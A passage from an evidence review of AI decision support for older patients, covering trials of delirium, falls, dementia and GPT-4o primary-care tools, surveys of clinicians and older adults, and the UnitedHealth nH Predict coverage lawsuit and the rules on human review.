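Doctors were free to ignore the messages, and the trial doesn't report how often they did. In the combined group, 663 patients had a positive result from the model but no completed form, and 59% of them had no diagnostic tests on record. Some patients may have declined testing, and some doctors may have had good reasons not to test. The measure is also imprecise because it includes common blood tests, such as those for thyroid function. Among patients with a negative result and no form, 34% had diagnostic tests on record.

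The trial counted diagnoses but didn't measure whether they helped patients or families. A diagnosis can help a family plan and lead a doctor to reconsider anticholinergic drugs. It can also frighten people, and some of the trial's diagnoses may have been wrong. Boustani and colleagues acknowledge that a US expert panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for cognitive impairment in primary care.

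### Referral after an emergency visit

A person who leaves an emergency department after a fall may well fall again. Brian Patterson's group at the University of Wisconsin built a model that estimates the risk of another visit for a fall within six months. When a doctor prepares to discharge a high-risk patient aged 65 or over, an alert recommends referral to a clinic for mobility and falls, which the doctor can accept or decline (Hekman, Cochran and colleagues, 2023, *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*).

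Doctors declined to refer patients to the falls clinic in about 70% of the visits that the software flagged. By April 2023, the software had flagged 1,326 visits at two emergency departments, and doctors had written 394 referrals. Of the 339 patients referred, 45 (13%, although the paper reports 15%) had booked an appointment. The clinic estimates that 80% of the patients referred to it from elsewhere attend.

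Hekman and colleagues had expected to prevent about one fall for every ten patients treated. At that rate, even if everyone attended, 45 appointments would prevent four or five falls among 1,326 flagged visits. Improving the model would hardly change this, because most of the potential benefit is lost after the model flags a patient. The team has since worked on its messages to patients and on follow-up after a referral.

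Some of the refusals were probably right. The researchers plan to record cases where a patient was already having physiotherapy, was in hospice or memory care, or was too ill to benefit. A low referral rate doesn't show how many suitable patients missed out, and the same caution applies to the medication advice that hospital doctors often left unused.

The study isn't randomised, but its design is better than a before-and-after comparison. Doctors see an alert only if the patient's risk is above a threshold, and patients just above and just below it should be very similar. If those just above have clearly fewer falls, the alert is the most likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, provides little evidence about patients far above the threshold, who may be the frailest. The study has no results on falls yet, and CenterWatch's *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening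 and Referral Tool* still listed it as recruiting in February 2026.

A falls clinic can also fail to help the patients who reach it. *Keeping Patients on Their Feet*, a 2026 evaluation of one clinic, reports that fewer than half of its recommendations were carried out. Emergency visits for falls or fractures were 39% lower in the year after the appointment than in the year before, but the confidence interval runs from 67% lower to 15% higher.

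Part of the problem is that the doctor has to raise falls prevention at a busy moment. *Development and Health System Deployment of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Chatbot Intervention* (2025) proposes telling patients directly, because emergency staff understandably put acute illness first. A patient with dementia might not be able to act on the message, so someone would also have to tell the family.

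### An LLM in primary care

The largest trial in this section, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma. Half worked as usual, while GPT-4o analysed the other half's notes as they typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officers could accept, change or ignore the advice.

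An expert panel judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for instance because the patient came back with the same symptoms or had a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the LLM group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

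The panel rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when officers had the LLM. However, officers could copy the LLM's text into the record, so the ratings may partly reflect the LLM's writing.

Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the LLM group died or were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. This main safety result is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge.

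The panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the LLM had shown a red signal. It rated the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and as mostly or definitely safe in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged only 28% of the officers' decisions to be justified. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions were presumably failures to act fully on sound advice, which makes under-reliance a bigger problem than over-reliance in these cases.

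An earlier version of the tool in the same clinics had the opposite problem. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The LLM's advice was potentially harmful in 115 cases (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable medicine. In 67 of those cases (58%), that advice appeared at least partly in the officer's final notes, whereas officers changed their notes in response to the LLM in 38% of all cases. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm, but the review had no control group.

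The two reviews looked at different cases, so they don't establish that the new version eliminated over-reliance. The later one covered only red signals, and very little of that advice was unsafe, so its overall figures mainly reflect how officers handled good advice.

These results have little direct bearing on geriatrics. Only 136 patients in the trial (1.5%) were over 55, and the earlier review included 14 aged 60 or over. The trial also excluded people who couldn't give consent because of impaired mental capacity, and most of its patients had infections. The LLM had far fewer opportunities for error with these patients than it would with Mrs Doyle and her eleven medicines.

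### Losing a skill

A clinician who uses AI for months may get worse at working without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

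The study compares two periods, so it has the same weakness as Mount Sinai's. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, especially if doctors reserved the AI for those at higher risk. A busier schedule could also have lowered detection. Sánchez treats the result as a signal for further research because it comes from a single study that doesn't rule out these explanations. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost the skill or had only become used to the AI's prompts and would readjust after a few weeks.

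Even if the loss is real, patients might be better off overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 9 and 14 percentage points, while the apparent loss without it was 6 points. If these figures held in one clinic, clinicians would have to work without AI in well over half of examinations before the average detection rate fell below its original level. The benefit for patients is less certain, because neither trial measured bowel cancer cases or deaths.

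Nobody seems to have done a comparable study of a geriatric skill, though recognising quiet delirium is an obvious candidate. If ward nurses come to expect the peach label to identify confused patients, they may look less carefully themselves. The delirium team would keep its skills, because its members still examine patients every day. If nurses also record patients' orientation less carefully because they trust the software, they will weaken the model's most important input.

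Loss of skill would also be harder to notice in delirium detection than in colonoscopy. Endoscopy units routinely count adenomas, so a drop shows up in their figures, but a ward that misses more delirium will record less of it, which looks like an improvement. To measure the effect, a hospital could hide the scores on randomly chosen wards for a week at a time, ask nurses which patients they think are delirious, and have trained examiners check every patient and tell staff about any case they find. Repeating this over a year would show whether nurses were getting worse, if the hospital had also tested them before it introduced the model.

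For many of the surgeons who look after frail older patients, the bigger danger may be that they never learn to judge whether a patient can go home. A trainee who always gets a discharge suggestion from software has less reason to work out why a frail patient can't manage at home. But a trainee on a ward without a geriatrician might learn something from good software. No study here tests either possibility.

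### Outcomes that would matter to older patients

These studies mostly measured what was easiest to find in the records. The Geriatrics 5Ms are a better list of what a trial should measure for older patients.

| | An outcome worth measuring | What these studies measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Days with delirium among all patients, including those ranked low | Delirium among examined patients; new dementia diagnoses |
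| Mobility | Falls, and whether patients can walk and dress themselves months later | Referrals and appointments so far |
| Medications | Total exposure to sedatives, and the harm they cause | Share of patients given each drug; dose per hospital day |
| Multicomplexity | Results for people who are frail, have dementia or take many medicines | Mostly averages for everyone |
| What matters most | Whether care matched the patient's stated wishes | Satisfaction with a visit, in the Kenyan trial |

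The last row is especially important for software that predicts which patients may die within months and prompts a doctor to discuss serious illness with them. A trial can easily count these conversations, but a doctor could raise the number by having short, bad ones, so the trial should also record what each patient said she wanted and whether her later treatment matched it. The trial also needs to follow patients the software ranks as low-risk, since their doctors may not start conversations they would otherwise have had.

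Khan and Khan want future delirium studies to record the burden of alerts, how clinicians respond and whether staff deliver the recommended care. The falls project shows why this is useful. If its patients fall just as often, the researchers will be able to see how many never got a referral, never booked or never attended.

Trials in older people can also be smaller, because the outcomes they measure are more common. A simple randomised trial needs about 22,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in an outcome that affects 2% of patients, as treatment failure did in Kenya. If the outcome affects 25%, roughly the fall risk that Hekman and colleagues expected near their threshold, the trial needs about 1,400. Randomising whole clinics or wards would increase both numbers.

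These savings depend on enrolling the patients who are most at risk. A trial that requires each patient's own consent will exclude Mrs Doyle if she is too confused that morning to give it, even though the software is meant for patients like her. Boustani and colleagues avoided this problem in Indianapolis, where the ethics board waived individual consent for the use of patients' records.

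## What clinicians and older people say about AI advice

The trials measured how often doctors followed advice, but few collected their reasons for refusing it. Interviews and surveys can show what clinicians and patients need, what they fear, and why they might turn advice down. But a clinician can sincerely promise to check every recommendation and still miss a wrong one, so these methods can't show whether clinicians would notice mistakes.

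### Surgical staff in Ulm

Early in the SURGE-Ahead project, researchers asked hospital staff what they would want from the software. *Expectations and Requirements of Surgical Staff for an AI-Supported Clinical Decision Support* (Uihlein, Beissel and colleagues, 2024) covers interviews with 15 people in April 2022: eight doctors, three nurses, two physiotherapists and two social workers. None worked on the project. The interviews lasted 14 minutes on average. Two researchers then sorted 399 quotes by topic. The number of quotes on each topic is only a rough guide to what came up most, because one person could supply several quotes on the same point.

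Staff mostly wanted help with paperwork. In 30 quotes they asked for an electronic record with everything in one place, and in 15 they asked for software that was easy to use. They named decision support as a benefit in only three. This makes sense in a hospital where staff still arranged discharges by telephone, fax and email, and where one social worker described 25 to 30 new cases a day.

The researchers classed nine of the 15 quotes about trust as critical, four as ambivalent and two as outright rejection. The critical quotes were not necessarily hostile; one senior trauma surgeon thought the software could well be reliable, but would still examine each case before acting on its advice.

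Many of those interviewed insisted that a human must make the final decision, but it is less clear how they would check the software's advice. Doctors said they struggled to find the right place for a patient after discharge because they had not learned enough about it, yet they would have to judge the software's discharge suggestions. One senior emergency doctor wanted doctors to keep the final decision and also valued software for handling more complex information than a doctor could. Both views are reasonable, but together they make doctors responsible for checking work they need the software to do. Giving doctors the final decision also doesn't ensure that they check the advice, since they could simply approve every suggestion.

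These interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and the information sheet did not explain what AI was. Staff had no working system to try, so they could only predict how they would respond to one.

### General practitioners, pharmacists and others

*The Impact of Digitalization on European General Practice* (Fuger, Niehoff and Zelko, 2026) reviewed 65 studies of how general practitioners (GPs) experience digital tools. Only seven concerned AI or decision support. GPs clearly found the tools useful in six of the seven, but findings were negative on ease of use in four and on GPs' commitment to using the tools in five. Their complaints included too many alerts, opaque algorithms and uncertainty about who is liable when a doctor follows the AI.

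Fuger and colleagues also record "actual use" in all seven AI studies, meaning that each study reported some use. Most GPs may still not use these tools. One of the seven studies surveyed 1,006 British GPs and found that only 20% used generative AI. The review's broader conclusion, that GPs use digital tools because they must, rests mainly on the other 58 studies, which covered things like video consultations and electronic records.

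American clinicians had similar priorities to the staff in Ulm. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care*, a 2026 survey of 170 clinicians in the Veterans Health Administration, found that 71% were more enthusiastic than apprehensive about AI. When asked for the three uses they most looked forward to, 75% chose automated notes but only 38% chose guidance during consultations.

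Doctors who favour AI tools don't always use them. *Expectations of Intensive Care Physicians Regarding an AI-Based Decision Support System* reports that 70% of 171 doctors favoured AI tools to help with clinical work, but 71% said they did not use any for it. Perhaps many had no suitable tool.

Some pharmacists already use chatbots to decide which medicines to question. *Artificial intelligence tool utilization in deprescribing practices among community pharmacists in Jordan* (Al Meslamani, Abu-Naser and colleagues, 2026) found that 33% of the 1,036 pharmacists surveyed reported doing this. The figure is rough because the researchers recruited whoever was willing to answer, and because the sample includes 97 trainees who should have been excluded under the study's own rules. Antibiotics were the most commonly reported target, which suggests that some pharmacists counted short courses as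 well as the long-term medicines that deprescribing usually concerns.

In the same survey, 41% of pharmacists said they had seen patients' health improve after deprescribing, and 9% had seen symptoms worsen. Nobody checked these reports against patients' records, and they cover all deprescribing, with or without a chatbot. The survey did not measure how pharmacists check a chatbot's answers, which matters because GPT-4o did poorly at this task in the American emergency department test.

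There seems to be no comparable survey of geriatricians or nursing-home staff. The closest is probably *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care*, a 2026 study of hospice staff and people caring for someone with dementia. Participants worried about privacy, the AI making up answers, and who was behind the software.

### Is more trust better?

Wider acceptance of AI advice helps patients only if clinicians accept right advice more readily than wrong advice. Much of this literature, however, treats trust as something to increase. Uihlein and colleagues write that transparency increases trust and therefore acceptance. *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a 2026 review, likewise says that explanations build trust and encourage adoption.

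The invented figures from the earlier worked example show what can happen otherwise. That clinician took up 64% of correct advice and resisted 65% of wrong advice. Suppose she comes to trust the software more in every case, so her uptake rises to 79% and her resistance falls to 50%. Her accuracy rises from 82.3% to 84.7% for patients the AI fits well, but falls from 69.4% to 67.9% for those it fits badly. If nine in ten patients were in the first group, her overall accuracy would still rise, hiding the loss in the second.

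Trust in AI advice is better based on evidence. A senior cardiologist quoted in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* would not fully trust a system until it had proved safe in the hospital's own patients. This condition is sound if the hospital also checks the system's safety in patients who are very old or have dementia.

Asking people how cautious they are is a poor substitute for measuring it. Staff in Ulm said that clinicians must critically assess every suggestion, but physicians in the dermatology experiment assessed every citation and still often gave up right answers when the AI was wrong. Favourable attitudes can also mislead, since clinicians who welcome decision support may leave most of its advice unused. In *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study in intensive care, nurses described AI as potentially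 useful, but the paper states that its findings don't establish that AI improves decisions.

A hospital could ask each surgeon how many of ten wrong AI recommendations they expect to catch, then mix ten into a set of test cases and count how many they catch. Surgeons who overestimated themselves would find that out, which they could not do from an interview.

### Three attitudes among older people

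In June and July 2024, researchers held five focus groups in Ulm with 30 people aged 65 and over. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2025) identifies three attitudes among the participants to a doctor who uses AI.

| Attitude | Trust in the doctor using AI | The patient's part | Explanation of the AI's advice |
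|---|---|---|---|
| Passive and trusting | Complete | None | Unnecessary |
| Proactive | Depends on explanation and involvement | May demand that the doctor use AI; adds missing facts | Very important |
| Sceptical | None, because of AI's errors and past misdiagnoses | May refuse AI; reviews its results with the doctor | Doubts that AI can be explained |

A proactive patient is probably the most helpful to a doctor trying to catch mistakes. If Mrs Doyle could read the facts behind the advice to stop her anticoagulant, she might notice that her stroke was missing. A sceptic might notice too, but might also refuse good advice. A trusting patient might know just as much and never mention it, so the doctor has to ask.

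Illness can change how a patient behaves, although Parchmann and colleagues call these attitudes personality traits. Participants expected severely ill people to be more open to suggested treatments and to question a doctor who offered less hope than the AI. A doctor who rightly rejected an over-optimistic AI recommendation would then also have to persuade the patient.

The participants also described automation bias without using the term. They expected doctors to get used to the software and to accept its results blindly when stressed or short of time. They also noticed that a second opinion may repeat the mistake in the first if both doctors use the same software.

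The researchers recruited mainly through mailing lists for older people interested in education, so the participants were well connected. They were also only imagining a hospital stay, and someone who sounds proactive in a seminar room may be much quieter the day after an operation.

### Stopping a medicine on an app's advice

Vordenberg, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Older Adults’ Perceptions of AI Tools for Medication Decisions*, surveyed 1,245 Americans aged 65 and over. Participants imagined that they had taken a medicine for years and had just learned of a reason to stop. The medicines were aspirin (in someone who had never had a heart attack or stroke), the heartburn drug ranitidine and the statin simvastatin. Participants rated, from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely), how likely they would be to stop each medicine if each of five sources advised it. The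 table gives the range across the three medicines.

| Source of the advice | Likely to stop (4 to 6) | Extremely likely (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinician | 91–95% | 60–69% |
| Pharmacist without access to the patient's record | 64–74% | 18–29% |
| AI app that reads the record, with a doctor's approval | 52–60% | 15–23% |
| AI app that reads the record and advises the patient directly | 41–50% | 9–17% |
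| AI app that asks questions and advises the patient directly | 39–47% | 10–16% |

Of the five sources, the app whose advice needs a doctor's approval is the closest to a clinician in the loop. Approval raised willingness to follow the advice by 10 to 12 percentage points compared with the same app advising patients directly, but willingness was still far lower than for the clinician alone. Participants may have suspected that the doctor would approve the advice without much thought. They may also have wanted a conversation, which an app's message does not offer. Having everyone rate all five sources together may have exaggerated the differences.

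The answers suggest a risk of under-reliance. Ranitidine left the American market in 2020 because it contained a probable carcinogen, so stopping it was clearly right. About half the participants said they were unlikely to stop taking it if an app directly advised them to. None of the three recommendations was plainly wrong, so the survey can't show whether older people would resist bad advice.

People with lower health literacy, which the survey measured by their confidence in filling out medical forms, were more willing to follow AI advice. They may also be the least able to spot a mistake. Black participants were less willing than white participants to follow a clinician's advice and more willing to follow an app's. Vordenberg and colleagues link the lower trust in doctors to experiences of discrimination. Someone can therefore favour AI because doctors have treated them badly, without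 knowing how accurate it is.

The participants' median age was 70, and they answered questions online about hypothetical decisions. Many people who say they would ignore an app's advice might well follow it if their doctor gave it in person and they never learned where it came from.

### What patients and carers know

Flanagan, Spurway and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 29 people with several long-term conditions in the English West Midlands in 2023, 17 of them aged 70 or over. One 75-year-old woman felt that doctors had sometimes prescribed without considering what she was already taking, and she hoped AI would mean she no longer had to check this herself. She also feared that a doctor might hand over a prescription without really looking at what the computer had produced. If both happened, neither she nor her doctor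 would be properly checking her medicines.

Other participants hoped AI would find problems early and give them clearer information. A 65-year-old man wanted some kind of second opinion built in, because AI is not foolproof.

Patients and carers can also supply facts that nobody has recorded. On the third day after her operation, Mrs Doyle needs help with most things. Her daughter can tell the team that Mrs Doyle was climbing her own stairs a week earlier, so they know how much of this dependence is new. If an earlier attempt to stop the sleeping tablet went badly, her daughter may be the only person who remembers. Mrs Doyle can tell them how much going home matters to her. In the Dutch part of OPERAM, conversations like these showed that some recommendations did not apply to the patient.

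Care staff may also have useful knowledge about a resident. *How do pharmacists navigate clinical uncertainty when reviewing polypharmacy?* cites British interviews, not about AI, with pharmacists, GPs and care-home managers. More complex deprescribing happened when care-home staff knew a resident's behaviour and needs. Pharmacists were also reluctant to stop a medicine that a hospital had started without first contacting the prescriber. A software suggestion to stop the medicine would not remove that reluctance, but it might if it included the original reason for the prescription.

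### When dementia prevents a correction

Linder, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, spoke to 12 people with early dementia who took at least five medicines, and to 14 carers. Both groups broadly favoured AI in medicine reviews if others had tested it well and it supported clinicians without replacing them. They disagreed about whether clinicians should always tell patients when they use it.

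One participant with dementia said that if she were in pain, she might not recognise where it was coming from, and would probably blame a side effect on something else. Such a patient may never report a drug reaction. Software that reads her record will find no sign of it, and neither will a clinician who checks the software's advice against the same record. Mrs Doyle's bladder drug could make her more confused for months while everyone blamed her dementia.

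Patients with dementia may also object without being able to explain why. One carer described a relative who became suspicious whenever her tablets changed colour or size, and would say that she used to take the pink one. The usual reason may be that the manufacturer changed the tablet, but one day she might be holding the wrong medicine, and staff who dismiss every such complaint as confusion would miss the error.

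A carer can take over much of this checking, but only if clinicians listen. One carer told Linder and colleagues that staff treated carers as an extra. Another participant, whose dementia affects language, found appointments stressful because they couldn't find the words. A longer appointment would help that person more than better software, although software that reduced paperwork might free up the time.

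These studies provide little evidence about people with advanced dementia. Linder and colleagues interviewed only people in the early stages, and Flanagan and colleagues excluded anyone who might lack the capacity to consent. Only one of the 14 carers was known to be over 60, so elderly husbands and wives are barely represented.

Mrs Doyle lives alone, so even her daughter may not know how she managed last month. If Mrs Doyle is delirious when the software suggests a nursing home, the surgeon could ring a neighbour or her GP to find out. If her condition and the ward allow it, he could also wait a few days for the confusion to ease and ask her again before her family gives up the flat.

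## An insurer's discharge algorithm and the rules on human review

If Mrs Doyle lived in the United States, her insurer would also have a say in where she went after hospital. Most people eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run for a fixed payment per member. These companies usually require approval before a patient enters a rehabilitation facility, and they can stop paying once they decide the patient no longer qualifies. One of the largest, UnitedHealthcare, gives much of this work to naviHealth, another subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay.

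In November 2023, patients' families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the software in place of doctors to cut off care. UnitedHealth denies this. The case directly concerns older patients, but the clinicians in the loop work for the insurer and don't treat those patients.

### What the software estimates and who reviews it

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of the process in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The filing covers patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. For these patients, nH Predict estimates length of stay, intensity of therapy, likely gain in function, risk of returning to hospital and the help needed after discharge. It also shows where similar patients went next. Thubron, in *UnitedHealthcare accused of using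 AI that denies critical medical care coverage*, reports that the estimates draw on the records of six million patients.

UnitedHealth says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only about 122 medical directors, who are physicians, can deny it. Coordinators pass a case to a medical director when they can't establish that care is medically necessary. UnitedHealth says that the directors then apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

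This is a strong human check on paper, but coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The estimate can therefore affect coverage even if no medical director sees it. A patient with a short estimate may face a review, and a possible denial, earlier than one with a long estimate.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff, describes a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019. nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer says that naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. The timing has two possible explanations. A doctor may have followed the estimate, or the estimate may have set the date of a review at which a doctor independently found that the patient no longer qualified.

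A large set of cases could separate the two explanations. If the estimate is close to the typical stay of similar patients, many patients will need longer, so doctors who review each case independently should often extend coverage beyond it. If coverage nearly always ended on the estimated day, it would be hard to believe that the doctors were doing this.

The documents also conflict over nH Predict's role in admissions. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the software decided admissions. According to the 2026 filing, coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of admission reviews since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some part of those reviews before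 then.

### Targets and time

The health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, dates the target to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

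For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. No coordinator could meet that target for every patient, so it presumably applied to an average. Even then, a coordinator who allowed one patient five extra days would have to offset them with shorter stays for other patients. Coordinators can't deny care, but they can refer a doubtful case to a medical director instead of approving it. If the reports are accurate, coordinators had the authority to approve longer stays but a strong personal reason not to.

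The subcommittee also obtained meeting minutes about two other UnitedHealthcare tools. One pointed reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's file, which they still had to verify, and saved six to ten minutes per review. The other sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a human. In early tests, it made reviews faster and increased the denial rate. According to the minutes, the rate rose because of contrary evidence that the original review had missed.

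That explanation may be correct, since a tool that finds overlooked evidence should change some decisions. But a higher denial rate can't show whether reviewers became more accurate or only more likely to deny. To find out, UnitedHealthcare would have needed independent doctors to judge the extra denials.

Reviewers at CVS, another large insurer, could see the software's recommendations in the case file. CVS told the subcommittee that it did not direct reviewers to read these recommendations or base decisions on them. That is weak protection, given how often clinicians in the experiments followed wrong advice. Hiding the recommendation until the reviewer had recorded a decision would be safer.

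Over the period the subcommittee studied, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Its denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. The company changed its contractor, procedures and software in the same few years, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them, though the timing is suspicious. The nursing facility figures also cover admission requests, whereas the lawsuit centres on stays already under way.

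It is also unclear whether medical directors have enough time. Knowing that there are 122 doctors is of little use without knowing how many cases each one decides and how long they spend on each. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked how many reviewers the company has, how many are doctors and how many requests it handles. They also asked whether AI is still barred from making final denials and what the company does to stop software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

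### What appeals can show

CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports that the families' complaint alleges nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% figure is the best-known claim about nH Predict, and HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that it is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed. It therefore gives almost no information about the denials that nobody challenged.

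Better data on appeals come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 at 19 companies, which according to PALTmed (2026) insure about 86% of Medicare Advantage members. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

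The table applies both sets of figures to 10,000 denials. It assumes that every reversed denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right. The first column also assumes that 0.2% of denials were appealed.

| | Families' complaint | Federal data |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,710 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
| Share wrong if all the unappealed denials were right | 0.2% | 17% |
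| Share wrong if all the unappealed denials were wrong | almost 100% | 99% |

The complaint's figures are compatible with almost any error rate. The federal data at least suggest that wrong denials were common, but an error rate of 17% would justify a very different judgement of the reviewers than one of 99%.

The patients who appeal are not a random sample. Families are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case or a doctor willing to support it, which would make denials look worse than they are. But a patient with dementia and no relative nearby may never appeal even a plainly wrong decision. Mrs Doyle could easily be one of these patients. Some reversals may also follow a document that the first reviewer never received, in which case the denial was reasonable on the evidence available.

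The federal figures also don't measure nH Predict's accuracy. They cover admissions in 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in 2023. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. If UnitedHealth is right that doctors made those decisions without the algorithm, the reversals are evidence that the doctors' own review was not careful enough.

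A proper estimate would need a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and independent doctors to judge each one without seeing the insurer's decision. The inspector general has reviewed individual cases before and, according to the senators' letter, found that large insurers had denied some post-acute care that traditional Medicare would have covered.

People who already live in nursing homes would be an important group to sample. The 19 companies denied 40% of these residents' requests for skilled care, compared with 11% of requests for other members. There may be legitimate reasons for the difference, but these residents are some of the frailest patients in the system. HHS OIG asked the Medicare agency to investigate, and the agency did not explicitly agree or disagree.

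### Where the lawsuit stands

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying because of the algorithm.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the two remaining claims depend on whether the company kept that promise. The court doesn't have to decide whether nH Predict is accurate or how many days of care Mr Lokken needed.

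The court has not yet said what a physician must do to count as having made a decision. UnitedHealth has kept its promise if a medical director reads the file and disagrees with the estimate when necessary. But if the director approves whatever arrives, a physician arguably hasn't made the decision, even though one signed it.

The *Order* (2026), issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on nH Predict's purpose and use, including whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also produce records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and the pay, performance and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors. Those records could confirm or refute the reports about the 1% target. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code, data or medical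 guidelines behind the tool, so the families will learn more about how staff used the estimates than about how good they were.

The order does not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The case is still a proposed class action, meaning the court hasn't yet allowed the families to represent other members. Magistrate Judge Elkins gave them until 31 December 2026 to request that permission and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

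### What the rules require of a human reviewer

Three sets of rules are relevant to human review of this kind of software. They apply to different users, and only Medicare's are aimed at insurers like UnitedHealthcare.

| Rule | The human's role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's guidance to insurers | Software may "assist" in predicting a stay, but the decision must rest on "the individual patient's circumstances" | Memo of February 2024, explaining rules that began to apply in January 2024 |
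| The US legal test for decision support, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets | The clinician can "independently review the basis" of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on it | In law since 2016; FDA guidance revised in January 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output | Applies to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, after a postponement in 2026 |

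Medicare's wording would not let an insurer end Mrs Doyle's stay solely because similar patients left after 16 days. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticized the memo for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing a patient's individual assessment. A doctor who has seen a prediction of 16.6 days can write a full individual assessment that arrives at the same number. The subcommittee wanted insurers to disclose how they use such software and to adopt rules that protect reviewers from its influence.

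The 2024 rules also let insurers use their own coverage criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and require an internal committee to oversee prior authorisation. These duties are easier to enforce than independent judgement, because an inspector can read a written policy or committee minutes.

The FDA uses its review test to help decide whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device. Software that passes this test and meets several other conditions falls outside device regulation. A STOPP warning about Mrs Doyle's sleeping tablet would pass easily. A learned discharge model that lists only the most influential factors is a harder case.

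The January 2026 revision relaxed the FDA's position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now generally doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This exception suits some drug warnings but is a poor fit for discharge planning, where several destinations may be acceptable.

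The test also concerns whether the software makes review possible, so a product can pass even if its users never review anything, or if they read the sources and are still misled, as physicians often were in the dermatology experiment.

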